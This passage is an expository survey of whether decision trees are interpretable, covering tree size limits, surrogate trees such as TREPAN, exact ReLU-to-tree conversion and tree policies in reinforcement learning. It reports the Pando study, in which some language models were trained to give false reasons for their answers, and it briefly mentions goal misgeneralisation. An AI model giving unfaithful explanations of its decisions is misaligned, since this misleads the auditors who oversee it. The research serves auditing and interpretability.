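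Lipton, Rudin and Räz agree that an enormous tree is not interpretable. They differ mainly in emphasis. Lipton warns that calling a model a tree doesn't show that people can understand it, and Räz would say the same of a tree with no size limit. Rudin's case for trees also depends on small trees predicting nearly as well as black boxes. Where they don't, an analyst has to give up either accuracy or readability.

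### The limits that researchers use

Researchers who need a readable tree usually set a maximum depth, as the benchmark in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* did for its standard trees. *Literati* (2026), which introduces a new tree-learning program, used a limit of 6 in one experiment. Upadhya and Cohen call depths from 2 to 6 "reasonable" and cite Souza and colleagues for that range. They also cite the animal survey as evidence that people are sensitive to the depth of paths and the number of leaves.

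The survey supports part of this practice. Its questions required paths of up to seven splits, and respondents classified animals correctly almost every time. People with some training can therefore follow a path of six splits if they know the subject. But a tree of depth 6 can have 64 leaves, nearly six times as many as the largest tree in the survey. When Izza and colleagues limited trees to depth 6, the tree for recognising letters had 64 leaves and the one for handwritten digits had 61. The experiments described here provide no good evidence that people can understand a tree of that size as a whole.

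Some limits on tree size are chosen for reasons other than readability. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) uses trees to divide people into groups and suggest what each group could change to get a better decision. It calls a depth of 3 the "practical sweet spot" because of computing time and solution quality. On one dataset, a tree of depth 4 took about 4.4 hours to compute, almost 13 times as long as one of depth 3, while the solutions improved only a little. A depth of 3 is probably also a good limit for readers, since it keeps the summary to eight groups, which is within the range that Piltaver and colleagues tested.

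Limiting depth is a crude way to keep a tree readable. A maximum depth of six rules out the eight-leaf chain, which people may find easy to read, but allows a balanced tree with 64 leaves. A depth limit also guarantees little when a model adds up many trees. *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator* describes a boosted model with 100 trees of depth 3. A single prediction from such a model can take 300 questions.

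A cap on leaves may not make a tree easier to understand, because a program can meet the cap by making each question harder. On a rice dataset, *Literati* used 20 leaves to match the training accuracy of an ordinary 40-leaf tree, by letting each split send several ranges of a feature's values to the same side. It is not yet known whether 20 leaves with complicated questions are easier to understand than 40 with simple ones.

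Some recent experiments do not show how a tree's size affects understanding. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people used a tree to work out the moves of a program that plays Ms. Pac-Man. They all worked with the same kind of model in the same game, which kept the task simple but made it impossible to compare trees of different sizes.

It is better to measure how well the intended readers understand a tree than to set a fixed limit on its size. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used trees to teach people to recognise patients who needed further tests for suspected cancer. More rules gave people more knowledge but also risked overloading them. The researchers found that people's understanding was related to the tree's characteristics, and they trained a model to predict it. When they used the model to choose trees for a second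 medical problem, Crohn's disease, both understanding and accuracy improved significantly. An analyst with fewer resources could still test a few dozen likely readers on trees with, say, 5, 10 and 20 leaves, asking them to classify cases and answer both "what if" questions and questions about the tree as a whole.

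## Can a decision tree explain a neural network?

A tree small enough to read can often reproduce most of a neural network's outputs, but rarely all of them. Many networks also have an exactly equivalent tree, but it is usually far too large to read, and its splits test weighted sums of features instead of single features.

### Growing a tree from a network's answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an early and influential method for growing surrogate trees. TREPAN only needs the network to label cases, so it can also be used on any other classifier.

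TREPAN first replaces the outcomes in the training data with the network's predictions. It then chooses splits much as an ordinary tree learner does, but generates extra cases when too few reach a node. For example, if only 12 loan applicants reach the node for people under 25 who have missed a payment, TREPAN generates more applicants who meet both conditions and uses the network to label them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split, so the lower splits were based on as much data as the upper ones.

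The extra cases are not always realistic. TREPAN draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path, so it could generate a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. The network will still label this applicant, and some of the tree's splits may end up describing how the network treats unrealistic applicants.

A split in TREPAN can also ask whether at least m of n conditions hold. The clinic's rule of "at least five of nine symptoms", which takes 252 leaves in an ordinary tree, needs only one such split. The algorithm decides which node to split next by computing

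priority = share of cases that reach the node × share of those on which the tree and the network disagree

TREPAN stops when nearly all the cases in each leaf have the same predicted class, or when the tree reaches a size limit. Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 splits and compared the results with C4.5 trees grown directly from the data.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Splits, C4.5 | Splits, TREPAN |
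|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer splits, but TREPAN's splits can contain several conditions, which makes them slower to read. If every condition is counted, TREPAN's tree was much smaller only on the protein data, where it had 36 conditions and C4.5's had 155. On promoters, TREPAN's tree had about twice as many conditions as C4.5's.

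The promoter tree agreed with the true classes more often than it agreed with the network. There are only two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, one of them is right. The figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on about 6 percent of cases. This is useful for prediction but a fault in an explanation, because someone who wants to understand the network needs the tree to reproduce its mistakes too.

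### What 95 percent fidelity can hide

Suppose a bank tests a surrogate tree on 1,000 applicants, 960 employees and 40 self-employed people. The tree agrees with the network on 938 of the employees and 12 of the self-employed, so its fidelity is 95 percent overall but only 30 percent among the self-employed. A self-employed applicant who uses the tree to find out why the network refused them will usually find a path that ends in approval.

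If overall fidelity is F and a group makes up a share s of the cases, the tree's agreement with the network in that group can be as low as

1 − (1 − F)/s

or zero, if this is negative. At 95 percent fidelity, agreement can fall to 50 percent in a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, and to zero in a group that makes up a twentieth.

The order in which TREPAN splits nodes can make this worse. A node that 30 percent of cases reach, with 90 percent agreement, has a priority of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. A node that 5 percent reach, with 60 percent agreement, has a priority of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. TREPAN splits the larger node first, which is the right choice for raising overall fidelity, but it may reach the size limit before it splits the smaller one.

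Even a tree with no splits can have high fidelity. If the network approves 95 percent of applicants, a tree that approves everyone has 95 percent fidelity and explains none of the refusals. Reporting fidelity for each leaf and for each of the network's possible predictions is much more informative. This is easy to do because the network can label as many cases as the analyst can supply, although the cases have to be realistic.

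### Choosing features that people understand

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, changed TREPAN to prefer familiar features. Their version uses an ontology, a formal list of the concepts in a field that records which ones are more general. It multiplies a feature's usual score by

log(number of concepts the feature covers) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

In a small loan example with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" keeps 27 percent of its score. By the same formula, "gender" keeps about 54 percent because it also covers "male" and "female". A feature missing from the ontology scores zero, so the tree cannot use it even if the network relies on it.

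The group tested both versions on 63 people in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (2021). The trees had up to 30 splits and imitated two networks, one that decided on loans and one that diagnosed heart disease.

| Task | Correct, TREPAN | Correct, with ontology | Time, TREPAN | Time, with ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 seconds | 24 seconds |
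| Judge a statement, such as whether education can affect the decision | 78% | 90% | 28 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Say what a person could do to change the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 seconds | 58 seconds |

Fidelity fell by only 0.1 percentage points for loans and 1.1 points for heart disease. Participants' answers were scored against the tree, not the network, so their accuracy in predicting the network also depends on the tree's errors. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the tree's, someone using the loan tree would predict the network correctly about 82 percent of the time with ordinary TREPAN and 88 percent with the ontology. The ontology therefore looks worth the small loss of fidelity.

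The evidence is limited because the study compared only six pairs of trees and its participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. The ontology may also lead a tree to use a familiar feature when the network uses a correlated one, and this would barely change the tree's fidelity.

### Rewriting a network as a tree

A tree that gives exactly the same outputs as the network avoids the problem of fidelity. Each hidden unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs this sum if it is positive, in which case the unit is on, and outputs zero otherwise. For all inputs that turn on the same units, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so it is a linear model. A tree can represent the whole network by testing whether each unit is on, one after another, and putting a linear model in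 each leaf.

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and three outputs in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*. The network chooses the action with the largest output. Its hidden unit is on when the second input, v, is above zero.

- If v is zero or less, the outputs are 0.001, 0 and 0, so the network chooses the first action.
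- If v is above zero, the outputs are 0.001, 0 and v. The network chooses the third action if v is above 0.001 and the first action otherwise.

The tree has three leaves, two of which give the same action, so the network reduces to checking whether v is above 0.001. This rule would be very hard to see from a list of the network's weights. If v were a car's velocity and the actions were "push left", "do nothing" and "push right", it would be a sensible rule for rocking the car out of a valley.

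Larger networks rarely simplify so well. Each of k units can be on or off, so the tree can have up to 2^k leaves before we remove the impossible combinations. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, points out that a first layer of 64 units gives 2^64 branches, or about 18 billion billion. Aytekin also converted a network with four hidden units, trained to approximate y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its units multiply negative sums by 0.3 instead of setting them to zero, but each still has only two cases. Inputs can reach only five of the 16 potential leaves.

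| Range of x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This table is a complete and readable explanation of the network, and it shows several faults in the network. The ranges are not symmetrical around zero, though x² is. The output is negative for x between about −0.12 and 0.21, even though a square cannot be negative. At x = 10, far outside the training data, the network predicts about 32 instead of 100.

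The table is readable mainly because there is only one input, so every weighted sum becomes a threshold on x. With two inputs, the splits in Aytekin's next example already test conditions such as −0.98x − 0.49y + 0.95 > 0. Researchers call a tree with such splits oblique. As *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) notes, an ordinary tree is the special case with only one nonzero weight at each split.

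A network with 30 features, one layer of 20 hidden units and one output has 641 weights and constants. A path through its tree tests 20 weighted sums of the 30 features and ends in a linear model of the same features, for a total of 651 numbers, including constants. The explanation of a single prediction is therefore slightly longer than the entire network, and the tree can have 1,048,576 such paths.

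The tree is large because it repeats tests. A network stores each unit once, but the tree needs a separate copy of that unit's test in every branch where it applies. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses the same fact to represent a large tree compactly as a network, showing that M units are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves.

### Which branches can one remove?

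Impossible branches are most common when there are few inputs. Twenty lines can divide a flat surface into at most 211 regions, so a layer of 20 units with two inputs can produce at most 211 of the roughly one million conceivable patterns. Chang and colleagues check branches as they build the tree and create only those that some input can reach. They prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the tree's size grows only polynomially with the width of the widest layer.

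The exponent in that polynomial can still be large. With two hidden layers, doubling their width multiplies the bound by 16 for a network with two inputs and by 256 for one with four. Consistent with this, the trees grew faster for CartPole, which has four inputs, than for Mountain Car, a task with two inputs in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley.

The main benefit in their experiments was faster automated checking, which doesn't require anyone to read the tree. They used a program to check whether a controller would always reach its goal from a range of starting positions. The check ran up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network for Mountain Car, and up to twice as fast for CartPole. Because the tree and the network always choose the same action, the result for the tree also holds for the network.

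*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) saves more space by building only the paths that observed data take. The tree matches the network exactly on those paths, but a new case that activates the network's units in an unseen pattern would need a new branch. An analyst who uses such a tree to look for rare failures can therefore miss those that don't occur in the observed data.

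*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward (loop-free) ReLU network has an exactly equivalent decision tree, but describes finding and storing all the regions as a challenge. Aytekin extends the claim to networks with any activation function, the rule that a unit applies to its sum. But if that function is a smooth curve, the tree needs infinitely many branches even for one unit, as Aytekin acknowledges. Replacing the curve with a few straight pieces makes the tree an approximation again. The conversion also does not directly cover today's language models, which use smooth curves and also multiply computed values together.

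### Trees that choose actions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. A small tree would be an attractive policy for a machine that engineers have to check. But imitating a network is harder in reinforcement learning than in ordinary prediction because mistakes accumulate. A tree that agrees with the network 95 percent of the time will differ from it about ten times in 200 steps. One wrong action can put the machine in a situation that the network never encountered, so the tree had no examples of it to learn from.

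VIPER, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, addresses this by letting the tree take control during training. The method records the situations the tree reaches, labels each with the action the network would have taken, adds these examples to the data and grows a new tree. It also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm. In CartPole, for example, the direction of the next push matters much more when the pole is about to fall than when it is upright.

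Even so, the tree only imitates a policy optimised in another form. Training the tree directly on the reward would be simpler, but gradient descent, the usual training method for networks, improves a model through many small adjustments. Moving a split's threshold slightly usually changes nothing until a case suddenly switches sides, so an ordinary split doesn't produce the gradual changes that gradient descent needs.

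Soft trees solve this by sending every case down both sides of each split, in proportions that change smoothly. The prediction is a weighted average of all the leaves. This makes training easy but spoils the explanation. Suppose a soft tree of depth 3 sends 70 percent of a case one way at each split. The leaf at the end of the most heavily weighted path then contributes only 0.7³, or 34 percent, of the prediction, and the other seven leaves contribute the rest. A person who read out that path would be leaving out most of the calculation. An analyst can convert the soft tree to a hard one, in which each case follows a single path, but the converted tree is a different policy and may perform worse. (The term is not always used this way. Chang and colleagues call their exact trees "soft", although every case in them follows one path.)

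*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes SYMPOL, which keeps the tree hard throughout training. When the tree acts, each case follows one path, and each split tests one feature. The algorithm treats the splits as smooth only when it works out how to adjust the tree, so the adjustments are approximate. But the tree that a person reads is the same one that earned the reward, so no performance is lost in a final conversion. This does not guarantee a small tree or a good policy. Marton includes a case study on detecting goal misgeneralisation, in which a program learns to pursue something that only happened to bring rewards in training. A readable policy is useful here because such a program can score well until its surroundings change.

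Other researchers use oblique trees, which split on weighted sums of features, accepting more complicated splits to get fewer of them. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) converts a ReLU policy network into an exactly equivalent oblique tree. *ORCAID* (2026) instead fits an oblique tree to a network's actions, with a linear model in each leaf, and drops unneeded features from those models. Its tree for Mountain Car has a depth of 3 and uses two features, position and velocity, so it contains at most 45 numbers, which a person could study in a few minutes. A tree of the same depth for a robot with 30 sensors could need 465 numbers, so depth alone is a poor guide to whether an oblique tree is readable.

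*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) also works with hard oblique trees. Its splits are similarly difficult to interpret, because a weighted sum of speed, angle and distance often has no obvious meaning. The bridge study describes shallow oblique trees as easy to inspect, but its illustration has only two features.

### Language models that follow a known tree

Researchers usually can't check whether a tree describes how a network really decides, because they don't know how the network decides. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the trees first. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters, to follow randomly chosen trees of depth 1 to 4. Each model read ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and answered yes or no. Some models learned to give the true reason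 for their answers, some a false reason based on other fields, and the rest no reason.

An automated investigator then received a model's answers to ten random cases and predicted the model's answers to 90 more. In most versions, one language model (GPT-5.1) wrote a rule and another (GPT-4.1) applied it. Some versions also had the output of a tool that examines the studied model's internal calculations. The table shows the share of correct predictions for models that gave no reasons.

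| Method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% |
| Ten answers and relevance patching | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% |
| Vote among trees that fit the ten answers | 97.3% | 86.6% | 66.2% | 58.2% |

Across all the language-model investigators, accuracy was 92 to 97 percent at depth 1 and 57 to 61 percent at depth 4, where guessing would give about 50 percent. Relevance patching, which traces an answer back through the model to score each field, helped the most. Several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores from most of these tools depended mainly on which field was being scored, and hardly at all on whether the model used it.

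The investigators got these low scores because they failed to find a perfect explanation of depth 4 or less, even though one existed every time. The language models were still following their trees. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that did so in more than 95 percent of validation cases, and tested the investigators on cases where the model's answer was correct.

Much of the failure comes from the small number of answers. A tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, and if they are equally common, ten random cases reach only seven or eight of them. Even an investigator that knew every split but had to guess the prediction in each unseen leaf would be right only about 74 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 87 percent at depth 3 and 97 percent at depth 2. TREPAN requires at least 1,000 cases before it chooses a single split. Zhong and colleagues found that every method improved with more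 answers, up to 50, and they suggest letting the investigator choose its own cases.

Finding the right fields was easier than finding the whole tree. At depth 4, relevance patching raised the F1-score for naming the fields from 34 to 57 percent, but prediction accuracy by less than 4 points. A tree of that depth uses only four fields but has 15 splits, whose thresholds can differ from branch to branch.

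Asking the model for its reasons helped most when the reasons were true, raising accuracy from 73 to 82 percent averaged over all depths. When the models had learned to give false reasons, asking lowered accuracy from 75 to 73 percent. An auditor can't tell from the explanation alone which kind of model they have, but can test the explanation by changing the fields it mentions and checking whether the model's answers change.

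Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. This inference is reasonable for the tools that gave no benefit even at shallow depths. The results at depth 4 are weaker evidence about larger models, because an auditor could usually ask far more than ten questions. The results at depth 1 also don't suggest that a small tree can sum up an ordinary language model, because the researchers had trained the models in the study to follow trees. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that language models store their rules as trees.

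A surrogate tree is most plausible for a language model that makes one narrow decision from a form, such as whether to approve a loan. An analyst could generate thousands of forms, record the model's answers and measure the tree's fidelity for each group of applicants. With free text, the analyst must first decide which features the tree can use, such as the length of a letter or whether it mentions debt. If the model responds to a feature the analyst left out, such as the applicant's tone, the tree can't reveal it.
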